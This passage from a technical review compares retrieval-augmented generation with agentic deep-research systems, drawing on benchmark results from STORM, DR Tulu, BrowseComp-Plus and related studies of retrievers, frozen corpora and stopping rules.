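The earliest of these experiments predates the commercial products. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an encyclopedia article about it.

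STORM first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics and picks five perspectives from them, then adds a sixth that covers the basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, an event planner would ask about transport and budgets. From each perspective, the model interviews a simulated expert for up to five rounds. The expert's answers come from web searches, and each question can build on earlier answers. STORM then outlines the article and writes it section by section.

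The researchers compared it with two simpler systems. The RAG baseline searches for the topic and writes from the results. Outline-driven RAG starts the same way, but also searches for each section title in its outline. GPT-4 wrote all the final articles. The test used 100 topics with recent Wikipedia articles, which served as the standard:

| System | Word overlap with the human article (ROUGE-1) | Share of its named entities (%) | Coverage (1 to 5) | Organization (1 to 5) |
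|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 28.52 | 7.57 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Outline-driven RAG | 44.26 | 12.57 | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| STORM | 45.82 | 14.10 | 4.88 | 4.82 |
| STORM without an outline | 26.77 | 7.39 | 4.37 | 4.87 |

Most of the improvement over RAG came from writing an outline and searching once per section, which a programmer can build into a fixed pipeline. The interviews added much less to the articles, but they improved the outlines. When GPT-4 wrote the outline, STORM's headings covered 45.91% of the named entities in the human-written headings. Without the interviews, they covered 39.30%, less than RAG's 42.38%.

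The gap between STORM and outline-driven RAG was larger in the ratings of experienced Wikipedia editors than in the automatic scores. The share of articles the editors considered well organized was 25 percentage points higher for STORM, and the share with broad coverage was 10 points higher. The language model's scores for organization were almost the same for both systems and highest for the version without an outline, so the editors' ratings are probably more reliable. The editors also noticed that STORM's articles reflected the bias of their web sources and contained made-up connections between unrelated facts.

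STORM could ask up to 30 questions per article and split each into several queries, so it could also read more than the baselines. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of asking follow-up questions from that of reading more.

### Qwen3-8B in four versions

The most detailed comparison comes from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, who turned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, into a research agent. They report results for four versions:

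1. In naive RAG, the software searches Google with the user's question, and the model answers from the top ten snippets.
2. In the untrained loop, the model can search Google, open web pages and search the text of scientific papers, with up to ten tool calls.
3. The fine-tuned version uses the same loop after training on about 16,000 example runs, most of them written by GPT-5.
4. The final version, DR Tulu, also went through reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge scoring its reports.

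Three of the four benchmarks are new here. ScholarQA has questions about scientific literature, HealthBench has medical questions and subtracts points for harmful answers, and ResearchQA has research questions from many academic fields.

| Qwen3-8B version | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
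| Untrained loop | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

(The fine-tuned version's four scores actually average 54.5, but the paper gives 53.9.)

The agent loop alone lowered the average score by 4.6 points, and training then raised it by 33.7. Without training, the loop lowered scores by about 10 points on HealthBench and ResearchQA and 15 on DeepResearch Bench, but raised them by almost 17 on ScholarQA.

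The gain on ScholarQA comes entirely from citations. A ScholarQA score averages a rubric score for content, answer precision (whether the answer stays relevant), citation precision, and citation recall.

| Qwen3-8B version | Rubric | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 69.2 | 92.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained loop | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
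| Reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Naive RAG got zero for half of the score because its prompt didn't ask for citations and it gave none. A builder could easily have told the model to cite the ten snippets. The untrained loop did cite, but its rubric score fell by 26 points, so its content was worse on all four benchmarks.

Leaving out the two citation parts gives a fairer comparison of content. ScholarQA scores are then 80.8 for naive RAG, 67.5 for the untrained loop and 95.6 for the final model, and the averages over all four benchmarks are 46.7, 34.5 and 67.4. On average, the untrained loop now trails RAG by 12 points instead of about 5. The final model's lead over RAG shrinks from 29 points to 21 but is still large.

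*Deep-Reporter* (2026) has a similar problem in its comparison of whole systems that write reports with images. Naive RAG scored 5.2 overall, a version of STORM 15.6 and the agentic workflow 27.2. But from RAG to the workflow, the score for section content only about doubled, from 6.4 to 12.2, while the score for keeping to "section anchors" rose from 0.6 to 38.5. Much of the overall gap therefore comes from keeping to section anchors, which naive RAG hardly did.

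### Why the untrained loop wrote worse reports

Qwen3-8B's problem was probably not the searching, because the same untrained loop did much better than naive RAG when the task was to find a short answer:

| | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 52.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Untrained loop | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |

The largest gain was on 2Wiki, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. This is the expected pattern if the loop helps by letting the model use one result to write the next query.

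On DeepResearch Bench, however, the loop's scores fell from 27.0 to 8.7 for depth and from 29.4 to 14.3 for comprehensiveness. The model may have written too little. The loop's system prompt includes a worked example that ends with a two-sentence answer, and despite a note in the prompt that real answers may be much longer, an untrained model could easily have copied the example's length.

GPT-5, a far stronger model, also did badly in this loop, scoring 61.1 on ScholarQA, 31.1 on HealthBench and 62.8 on ResearchQA. With its own search tool and a prompt that asked for a structured, multi-paragraph report, it scored 74.8, 59.5 and 78.2. So Qwen3-8B's small size can't fully explain its low scores, and the prompt or the tools are probably partly at fault. This comparison leaves out DeepResearch Bench because the paper's figures for GPT-5 on it contradict each other.

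Another system in the same paper, WebThinker, shows how much the form of the answer matters. It uses a 32-billion-parameter model and has a default mode and a report mode. On ScholarQA, its answers averaged 92 words in default mode and 4,417 in report mode. Switching to report mode with the same trained model raised the average score over the four benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2, while the number of tool calls on ScholarQA rose only from 6.9 to 8.2.

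This makes it hard to attribute DR Tulu's 21-point lead over RAG to its searching. DR Tulu was fine-tuned on thousands of long, cited answers, so it learned to write them as well as to search. The RAG version didn't have this training, which would probably have closed some of the gap, and possibly much of it.

Shao, Asai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of searching when they capped trained versions of the model at 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Scores typically leveled off at about five calls, though the version trained with reinforcement learning sometimes improved with up to ten. Training and tools stayed the same, so this is better evidence that a few extra searches help with reports. It is also evidence against running this model for dozens of rounds, although its training had mostly involved short runs.

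### QwQ-32B in a report pipeline

The *DR Tulu* results also include QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, both with naive RAG and in WebThinker's report mode, which follows a fixed order of steps.

| QwQ-32B version | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 41.9 | 24.5 | 60.9 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Report pipeline | 45.2 | 36.5 | 72.8 | 37.9 | 48.1 |

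Neither version produced citations, so both scored zero on the citation half of ScholarQA and the comparison is fair in that respect. The pipeline raised the average score by 6.2 points without extra training, whereas Qwen3-8B's free-running loop had lowered it. One plausible reason is that the pipeline guarantees a full report, so an untrained model can't stop after two sentences.

On DeepResearch Bench, naive RAG outscored the pipeline on all four parts of the score. The biggest difference was in following instructions, where RAG scored 47.0 and the pipeline 43.2. A pipeline that always produces the same kind of report may be worse at adapting to the request. Shao, Asai and colleagues saw an extreme case in Ai2 ScholarQA, a pipeline for literature reviews. They asked it to name, in fewer than ten words, the two scientists who first isolated a certain soil bacterium. It replied with two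 full sentences, the second about a different species.

QwQ-32B is four times the size of Qwen3-8B, but using it instead for naive RAG raised the score by only 5.4 points. After training, Qwen3-8B scored well above both versions of QwQ-32B.

### ReAct and a trained agent on DeepResearch Bench

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRAG-R1*, trained agents that can edit their own memory. The agent keeps its plans, thoughts and search results in a stack, and it can remove recent items that turn out to be wrong or replace them with a summary. The researchers trained it on questions with short answers, then tested whether the skill carried over to reports:

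| System | RACE | Effective citations per report | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 36.68 | 2.93 | 10.86 |
| ReAct | 42.21 | 4.69 | 23.78 |
| Enterprise Deep Research | 40.99 | 12.28 | 23.70 |
| AgenticRAG-R1 | 43.60 | 20.42 | 32.34 |

If all four rows used the same model, the ReAct loop would account for most of the improvement in report quality (5.5 points), and training would add only 1.4. This is nearly the opposite of the *DR Tulu* result.

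But it isn't clear that they did. The paper names Qwen2.5 as the backbone for all its experiments, in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and shows a sample report from the 7B model, but it doesn't name the model behind each row of this table. Enterprise Deep Research is the most doubtful row, since *DR Tulu* includes it among pipelines that often run on proprietary models. The search tool is uncertain too, because the paper describes a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the sample report cites medical reviews and a company's web page.

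The scores are also surprisingly high for a 7B model. In Du and colleagues' original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a search tool scored 40.67, below the score in the ReAct row, and Qwen3-8B's untrained loop scored 18.2. Different judges and prompts could explain some of the difference, but the table is weak evidence until someone confirms which models were used.

Dividing the number of effective citations by citation accuracy suggests that AgenticRAG-R1 cited sources for roughly 63 statements per report, of which about 43 lacked support. ReAct cited sources for about 20, of which 15 lacked support. Training therefore made citations more reliable on average, but a reader would also encounter nearly three times as many unsupported ones. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages over all the reports.

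The same paper does name the backbone model for its short-answer tests. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over seven question sets. The RAG column shows the better of two baselines. That baseline isn't one-pass RAG, because it retrieves at fixed intervals while the model writes.

| Qwen2.5 size | No retrieval | RAG at fixed intervals | ReAct | AgenticRAG-R1 |
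|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15.7 | 23.2 | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 3B | 18.3 | 20.2 | 26.0 | 33.6 |
| 7B | 23.3 | 23.6 | 31.0 | 36.6 |

The smallest model scored 6 points lower when it decided when to search than when it followed a fixed schedule, while the two larger models scored 6 to 7 points higher. A model apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from controlling its own searches, and training can lower that minimum.

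### When the fixed pipeline won

Naive RAG is a weak baseline, since many companies already use something better. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., 2026) compared an agent with "enhanced RAG", a fixed pipeline that decides whether a question needs retrieval, rewrites the question, retrieves documents, and uses a small model to rerank them by relevance. The agent's only tool was retrieval, and it took at most three turns.

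The comparison covered four dimensions: deciding when to retrieve, rewriting queries, refining the list of documents, and the effect of the underlying model. The data came from a financial question set (FiQA), a forum about English grammar (CQADupStack), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER) and general questions (Natural Questions). NDCG@10 measures how well a system places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results, with 100 as a perfect score.

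| Test | Measure | Plain RAG | Enhanced RAG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to retrieve, FiQA | F1 | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| When to retrieve, grammar forum | F1 | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| When to retrieve, FEVER | F1 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting, average of four sets | NDCG@10 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the documents, average of two sets | NDCG@10 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Final answers on FiQA, Qwen3-32B | % judged correct | not tested | 95.5 | 91.8 |

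The agent was excellent at recognizing questions outside a narrow subject, such as a cooking question sent to a financial assistant. On FEVER, it retrieved documents for only 49.3% of the claims that needed checking, and about 94% of the retrievals it made were appropriate. These scores imply that it retrieved too rarely, although Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest that it retrieved too often. It probably relied on its own knowledge for the other claims, which is worrying in a system meant to check facts.

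The agent rewrote queries better than the fixed pipeline did. Asked where to "park" an emergency fund, for example, it searched for the best places to keep one "for safety and liquidity". Its rewriting helped most on FEVER, raising the score from 66.2 to 83.1, though the pipeline's rewriting reached 81.1 there. The agent's largest lead over the pipeline was 7.8 points, on the general questions. On FiQA and the grammar forum, however, the user's own words worked better than either kind of rewriting.

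The agent was weakest at searching again. It did so only 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents it then found were the same as before. The fixed pipeline's reranker improved the list much more. Rewording the same question tends to find the same documents, whereas in the desalination example the page about the idle plant leads to a new question about contracts.

On FiQA, the pipeline's final answers were better by about 3 to 4 points with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. With the 0.6B model, the agent scored higher, at 58.4% to the pipeline's 51.4%. But ReAct did poorly at 1.5B, so model size alone doesn't determine which design works better. The percentages depend on an LLM judge. On the grammar forum, that judge agreed with people on 65.4% of answer pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 71.9%.

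Averaged over the models tested, the agent also used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long on FiQA, and used 3.6 times as many and took 1.4 times as long on the grammar forum. With Qwen3-32B on FiQA, the agent took 94 seconds on average, compared with 63 for the pipeline, and its answers were slightly worse.

These results are useful for building a question-answering service but less relevant to deep research, because the agent rarely searched more than once and never wrote a report. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the designs so that the agent chooses and words the queries and a reranker sorts the results. A deep research agent could use a reranker in the same way.

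### Unequal budgets and noisy scores

None of these comparisons gives the systems the same number of tokens. Naive RAG in *DR Tulu* reads ten snippets, while the loop can read ten from each of several searches, plus whole pages. Anthropic's 90.2% improvement has the same problem. A fairer test would give RAG 50 or 100 snippets and ask it for a full report. Extra tokens can't explain the cases in which the agent lost, because there it read more and still did worse.

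The search tools differ too. DR Tulu used its paper search for about 90% of its calls on ScholarQA, while naive RAG could only search Google. DR Tulu's score of 88.3 on that benchmark is therefore partly due to a search tool better suited to scientific questions.

Individual scores also vary from run to run. Shao, Asai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 through their loop twice, and its two scores for the same question differed by an average of 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA. One cause is Google, which returned only 7.7 of the same top-ten snippets on average when sent the same query twice within a short time. Over 900 and 776 questions, most of this variation averages out, and by a rough calculation it would usually move the overall score by a point or less. The untrained loop's 10-point losses are therefore too large to be this kind of noise. DeepResearch Bench has only 100 tasks,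 so QwQ-32B's 2.4-point loss in the pipeline and AgenticRAG-R1's 1.4-point gain over ReAct could easily be noise.

The models are a bigger limitation. Most have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and developers now train many models to use search tools before releasing them. Qwen3-8B's failure in an untrained loop is therefore a poor guide to how Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would perform. The result is more relevant to a company that wants to run a small open-weight model on its own computers, because adding a loop without training the model could make its reports worse.

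### Where extra searches are worth paying for

Repeated searching helps most when the system can't write the next query until it has read earlier results. Jiang and colleagues raised the limit on ReAct from 10 steps to 30, and its score rose from 18.2 to 29.0 on 2Wiki and from 15.7 to 22.2 on Bamboogle, both of which require combining facts. On TriviaQA, where many questions ask for a single fact, it rose only from 28.8 to 31.7. Another agent, Search-R1, did worse on Bamboogle with more steps, dropping from 37.1 to 28.2.

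More steps can also make up for bad queries that a simpler system would never have written. In one recorded run, AgenticRAG-R1 was asked to name the 2012 military science fiction film by Peter Berg that Jason Snell worked on. Its first three searches left out Snell's name and found nothing useful. The fourth, which was almost the user's original question, led to *Battleship*, and a fifth confirmed it. One-pass RAG searches with the user's question, so it might have found the film on its first search.

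For reports, the value of iteration depends more on whether the model can turn what it finds into a good answer. An untrained model seems to do better in a pipeline that forces it to make an outline and write every section. With suitable training, even a small model can manage the process itself at low cost. DR Tulu averaged 4.3 tool calls and about $0.002 per ScholarQA question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's deep research. The paper gives no cost for naive RAG, so we don't know how much extra the improvement costs per question. Most of the expense was in the earlier reinforcement learning, which took about 27,000 GPU-hours.

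The water utility could therefore keep a fixed pipeline with a reranker for questions about tariffs or reservoir levels, where a second search would mostly return the same documents. It could run extra searches only for open questions like the council member's.

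## Experiments with a frozen corpus

The water utility knows what is in the library its RAG system searches, but a deep research agent usually searches the live web, where nobody can tell how complete a search was. Two runs of the same agent may also retrieve different pages. The agent needs its own rule for when to stop.

These features make it hard to tell whether a good answer came from the search engine or from the model. To separate the two, researchers freeze the corpus by copying a set of documents and having every system search that copy.

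### Unknown recall

A search's recall is the share of the relevant documents that it found. Someone could read all 3,000 documents in the utility's library and mark, say, 40 as relevant to the council member's question. If the RAG system retrieved chunks from five of them, its recall was 12.5%. Someone could also check whether the 17 pages that the deep research agent opened were relevant, but nobody knows how many relevant pages the web holds. If all 17 were relevant, the agent's recall would be 85% with 20 relevant pages on the web and under 1% with 2,000.

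Very large fixed collections have a milder form of this problem. For search tests over 553 million documents, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (*CMASS*, 2026) had AI agents look for relevant documents and for answers that might be missing from the answer key. The researchers call the result a best effort because nobody can check every document.

The web also changes between runs. Google's results vary even when an agent repeats a query immediately. Shao and colleagues found that the results differed more after a week, which makes scores from different weeks harder to compare.

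### Deciding when to stop

One-pass RAG stops after retrieving $k$ chunks. For an agent, *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with misleading evidence, treats stopping as one more action. After $t$ searches, the history $H_t$ contains the question, the queries and the text they returned. The agent then picks its next action $u_t$, which is either a query from the set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible queries or a decision to stop:

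$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \mathcal{Q} \cup \{\text{stop}\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing. The choice is difficult because $H_t$ contains nothing about what the next search would find. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks require complete lists of answers, suggests that judging when a list is probably complete may be the most important skill for such tasks.

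Some researchers give the agent a rule for when to stop searching. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores the usefulness of each search during training and stops the agent after several low scores in a row. With a threshold of 0.2 and a limit of three low scores, an agent with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 would stop after its fifth search. The rule in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) depends mainly on novelty. It recommends stopping when searches have returned almost no new documents for many rounds and attempts to redirect the agent have failed.

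Novelty can fall because the agent's queries are too similar, even when the corpus still holds useful evidence. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 26,482 recorded runs of one research agent. All ten results of the first search were new, but the average fell to 7.6 for the second search and 3.9 from the eighth onward. Successive queries were also much more alike than queries from different runs. An agent that keeps rewording "desalination cost" will soon stop finding new pages, even if it has never searched for leaking pipes. The novelty rule partly guards against this by favoring redirection while parts of the question remain uncovered, but it can only account for parts that someone has thought of.

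Agents that decide for themselves when to stop searching seem to do so for poor reasons. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely acted on their own judgments of the evidence when deciding whether to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Agents with a stated budget stopped at the deadline. Several models still did as well with a stated budget as with an enforced stopping rule, so a good score doesn't show that an agent stopped for a good reason.

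### How BrowseComp-Plus froze the web

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about obscure facts. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a fixed corpus for it:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed on 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages, dropping another 137 questions because at least one page could not be retrieved.
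3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue and searching for missing evidence. This left 830 questions.
4. To add distracting pages, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each.

The corpus has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words. A typical question has six evidence documents, of which about three contain the answer.

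Chen and colleagues then gave the same models two retrievers, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 is a keyword method from the 1990s that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, with rare words counting more. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a modern encoder used to compare queries and documents as vectors, as in ordinary RAG. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with the encoder (%) | Searches with BM25 | Searches with the encoder |
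|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The retriever therefore accounts for 7 to 21 points here, with everything else the same. The agent's reasoning setting can matter as much. With the encoder, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% on its low setting, with about two searches per question, and 34.6% on its high setting, with about 24.

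For these questions, finding the evidence is harder than using it. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the evidence documents directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%.

The results also test repeated searching more fairly than most comparisons of RAG with agents, because the number of retrieved documents can be kept roughly equal. When the encoder searched once with the full question, its top 100 results contained 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's 22 searches returned about 109 results, including some repeats, which contained 79.0%. With BM25, one search found 4.7% and GPT-5's 23 searches found 61.7%. Some of this gain may come from what GPT-5 learned in training, since it can guess an answer and search for it by name. But much of it probably comes from using the results of one search to write the next query.

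### Is keyword search enough?

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) found that DR Tulu did better with BM25 than with two modern encoders, whereas BrowseComp-Plus suggests that agents need a modern encoder. *SAGE* tested DR Tulu on 600 questions that each describe one scientific paper, using collections of about 40,000 to 50,000 papers in each of four fields. With ten results per search, the agent found the right paper 81.2% of the time using BM25, 63.0% using the encoder gte-Qwen2, and 49.3% using ReasonIR, an encoder trained for questions that need reasoning.

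Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to DR Tulu's tendency to string keywords together in its queries, as in "RetinaQA ACL 2024 authors GrailQA s-expression citations", whereas developers train encoders on natural language. This can't be the whole explanation, because Search-R1 writes its queries in natural language and also did far better with BM25, scoring 35.0% with it and 17.5% with gte-Qwen2. The questions probably favor keywords, since they often name another paper or a dataset. SAGE's documents are also about twice as long as those in BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer usually appears near the beginning of at least one document, which makes it easier for an encoder to capture.

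Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, returned to BrowseComp-Plus in May 2026 and argued that earlier tests had set up BM25 badly. BM25 scores a document $D$ for a query $q$ roughly as

$$\sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,D)}{f(w,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

where $\text{IDF}(w)$ is higher for rarer words, $f(w,D)$ is how often word $w$ appears in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The setting $b$ controls the penalty for long documents, and $k_1$ controls how much repetition counts. In a document of average length, ten mentions of a word are worth 1.7 times as much as one mention at the default $k_1$ of 0.9, but 7.4 times as much at 25. In a 5,000-word page, a single mention may be incidental, so the higher value makes sense.

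On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing BM25's $k_1$ from 0.9 to 25 and $b$ from 0.4 to 1 raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 with BM25 scored 74.6% in the Pi-Serini system. Chen and colleagues' runs scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the encoder when Hsu and colleagues rescored them with their own judge.

This shows that keyword search can be enough for a capable agent, but not that it is better than an encoder. Hsu and colleagues picked the settings using 100 of the benchmark's own questions. Their agent could also page through up to 1,000 results per search and read whole documents, while the earlier agents saw only the beginnings of five documents. A fair comparison would give an agent using the encoder the same tools, since reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score by 8 points in Chen and colleagues' tests.

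Pi-Serini's more useful finding is that agents don't look at some of the evidence their searches return, a problem that a better retriever can't fix. With GPT-5.5, 94.7% of the evidence documents appeared somewhere in the search results, but the agent saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because 13.5 searches with 1,000 results each could cover up to 13% of this small corpus.

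Hsu and colleagues also tested a simple stopping rule. After 210 seconds, the software blocks the search tools and prompts the model to answer, and after 300 seconds it ends the run. Raising the limit to an hour increased GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 82% to 83% on 100 questions.

The choice of retriever thus depends on the agent's queries, the documents and the tools for reading them. Researchers can also adapt the retriever to the way agents search. Ordinary retrievers treat each query separately, which is fine for one-pass RAG, but an agent makes a series of queries. *ITER* gives the retriever the main question, the earlier queries and the agent's latest reasoning along with the current query, and trains it to rank pages lower if the agent has already read them. On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised one agent's success rate to 49.2%, compared with 45.3% for a version given only the current query.

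### Searching without an index

An agent can also search a corpus without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) gave models the corpus as plain files and let them search it with terminal commands, an approach they call direct corpus interaction. The main command, `grep`, lists every line that contains a given piece of text. An agent can combine commands to find, for example, the files that mention both a person and a year, and then read a few lines around each match.

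With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent using terminal commands scored 80.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and cost $1,016, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 using the Qwen encoder. The agent with terminal commands ran in Claude Code, a polished commercial tool, which may explain some of the gain. A simpler setup with GPT-5.4 nano gives better evidence. On 100 questions, the model scored 45% with the encoder, 61% with only `grep` and file reading, and 73% with a full set of commands.

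On average, this agent found 28.0% of the documents containing the answer, compared with 56.7% for the agent with the encoder. It still did better because it could go straight to the relevant lines of a document and check them, and one good document is often enough for a short answer. The Claude results fit this explanation. The version with terminal commands correctly answered 176 questions that the encoder version got wrong, and for 59 of them the encoder version had already retrieved every document containing the answer.

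Searching every file becomes slow as the corpus grows. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the corpus and reran the Claude agent on the same 100 questions. Increasing the corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 of the questions.

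In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. For each query, BM25 selects up to 1,000 documents to copy into a folder, and the agent uses terminal commands only in that folder. The table compares this approach with other methods on corpora of different sizes, using the same questions within each row.

| Search method | Model | Questions | Accuracy at 100,000 documents (%) | Accuracy on the larger corpus (%) |
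|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3-32B | 830 | 3.5 | 5.4 (9.8 million) |
| Qwen encoder | Qwen3-32B | 830 | 10.4 | 7.1 (9.8 million) |
| BM25, then terminal commands | GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | 77 | 81 (1 million) |
| Terminal commands only | GPT-5.4 nano | 100 | 71 | 60 (1 million) |

With 100 questions, the rise from 77% to 81% could easily be chance. Terminal commands alone did worse on the larger corpus mostly because 33 runs hit the time limit, compared with 7 on the smaller one. Zhuang and colleagues ran everything on a laptop, so a faster computer would probably have narrowed the gap. The added documents came from a general collection of educational web pages, so they made the corpus bigger without adding many of the plausible but wrong pages that are common on the real web.

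### CORE and 553 million documents

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) tests how much text a search should return. It compares three harnesses that use the same encoder and index. A harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls and decides what goes into its context. The CORE harness retrieves 300 passages, reranks them, and shows the agent one short snippet from each of the best ten. The agent can ask for more text around a snippet, and the harness doesn't show it the same snippet twice.

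| Corpus | Questions | Tongyi DeepResearch harness (%) | OpenResearcher harness (%) | CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,195 web documents | 830 | 84.7 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 30.2 | 42.7 | 51.3 |
| 553 million web documents | 57 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 68.4 |

These scores are for GPT-5.4. On the smallest corpus, the Tongyi harness returned about 26,300 tokens per search and CORE about 3,400, so the agent did better with CORE while receiving much less text. With a smaller model, encoder search alone scored 62.6%, choosing snippets raised this to 70.8%, and the tools for managing context raised it to 80.1%.

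Accuracy is higher on the corpus of 553 million documents than on the one of 6 million, but the rows can't show how corpus size affects accuracy, because each has different questions. Vuong and colleagues compare the harnesses within each row and find that CORE's lead over OpenResearcher grows with the corpus, from 3.5 to 8.6 to 12.3 points. This is weak evidence, because 12.3 points is only seven questions out of 57, and OpenResearcher already scores 91% on the smallest corpus, which leaves CORE little room to improve. CORE made 41% fewer errors than OpenResearcher on the smallest corpus, 15% fewer on Wikipedia and 28% fewer on the largest, so its relative improvement doesn't grow steadily with corpus size.

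In the largest corpus, CORE answered 68% of the questions correctly while retrieving only 20% of the relevant documents. Many documents in the corpus repeat the same facts, so an agent doesn't need most of them. In *CMASS*, which expands the 57-question set to 80, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% correctly after retrieving 12.1% of the relevant documents.

But it also answered 52.5% correctly without searching. Developers may have trained newer models on pages that contain these answers, or the models may know more. A high score with search therefore no longer shows that the agent found the answer by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes checking this by removing all the evidence documents from the index and observing how the agent behaves.

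### Open-ended questions and the missing parts of the web

Low recall does little harm when one document is enough to answer the question. It matters more in a report, where a study the search missed may contradict one it found. Most of these experiments can't measure that harm because they score short answers. DRBench Pro is an exception, since it grades whole reports written from a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

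SAGE partly tests open-ended research through 600 open-ended questions. In one, a researcher describes a project on how several learning agents reach an equilibrium and asks for background and methods papers. The answer key contains two closely related papers, worth two points each, and the papers that both cite, worth one point each. If there were ten shared references, an agent that found one of the main papers and three references would score 5 out of 14, or 36%.

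When each search returned ten results, DR Tulu scored 33.0% with gte-Qwen2, 30.7% with BM25 and 26.2% with ReasonIR. BM25 lost the large lead it had on short-answer questions, perhaps because open-ended questions give fewer exact names to search for. Hu and colleagues suggest that DR Tulu's queries were too similar to reach most of the relevant papers with any retriever. It made only about four searches per question. The scores may be too low, because the agent gets no credit for a useful paper unless both main papers cite it. SAGE also scores only which papers the agent names, not how well it explains or compares them.

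Freezing a corpus makes the task easier in ways that are hard to undo. On SAGE's short questions, DR Tulu scored 42.0% with its usual web search and up to 81.2% on the fixed collection, which always contained the right paper. SAGE includes only open-access papers, and BrowseComp-Plus dropped questions whose evidence pages the researchers couldn't download, so neither tests what an agent does when a page is blocked. The answers in both benchmarks also stay the same over time, and an agent rarely has to decide which source to believe. For the desalination report, by contrast, the latest cost estimate may have appeared last week, the best study of wastewater may be behind a paywall, and the most detailed page on desalination may belong to a company that builds the plants.

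## Training without an answer key

Developers can use an answer key to train an agent as well as to test it. Reinforcement learning requires many tasks and an automatic score, called the reward, for every attempt. Scoring short answers is easy, but scoring reports is the main difficulty in training agents to write them.

### Rewards that a program can check

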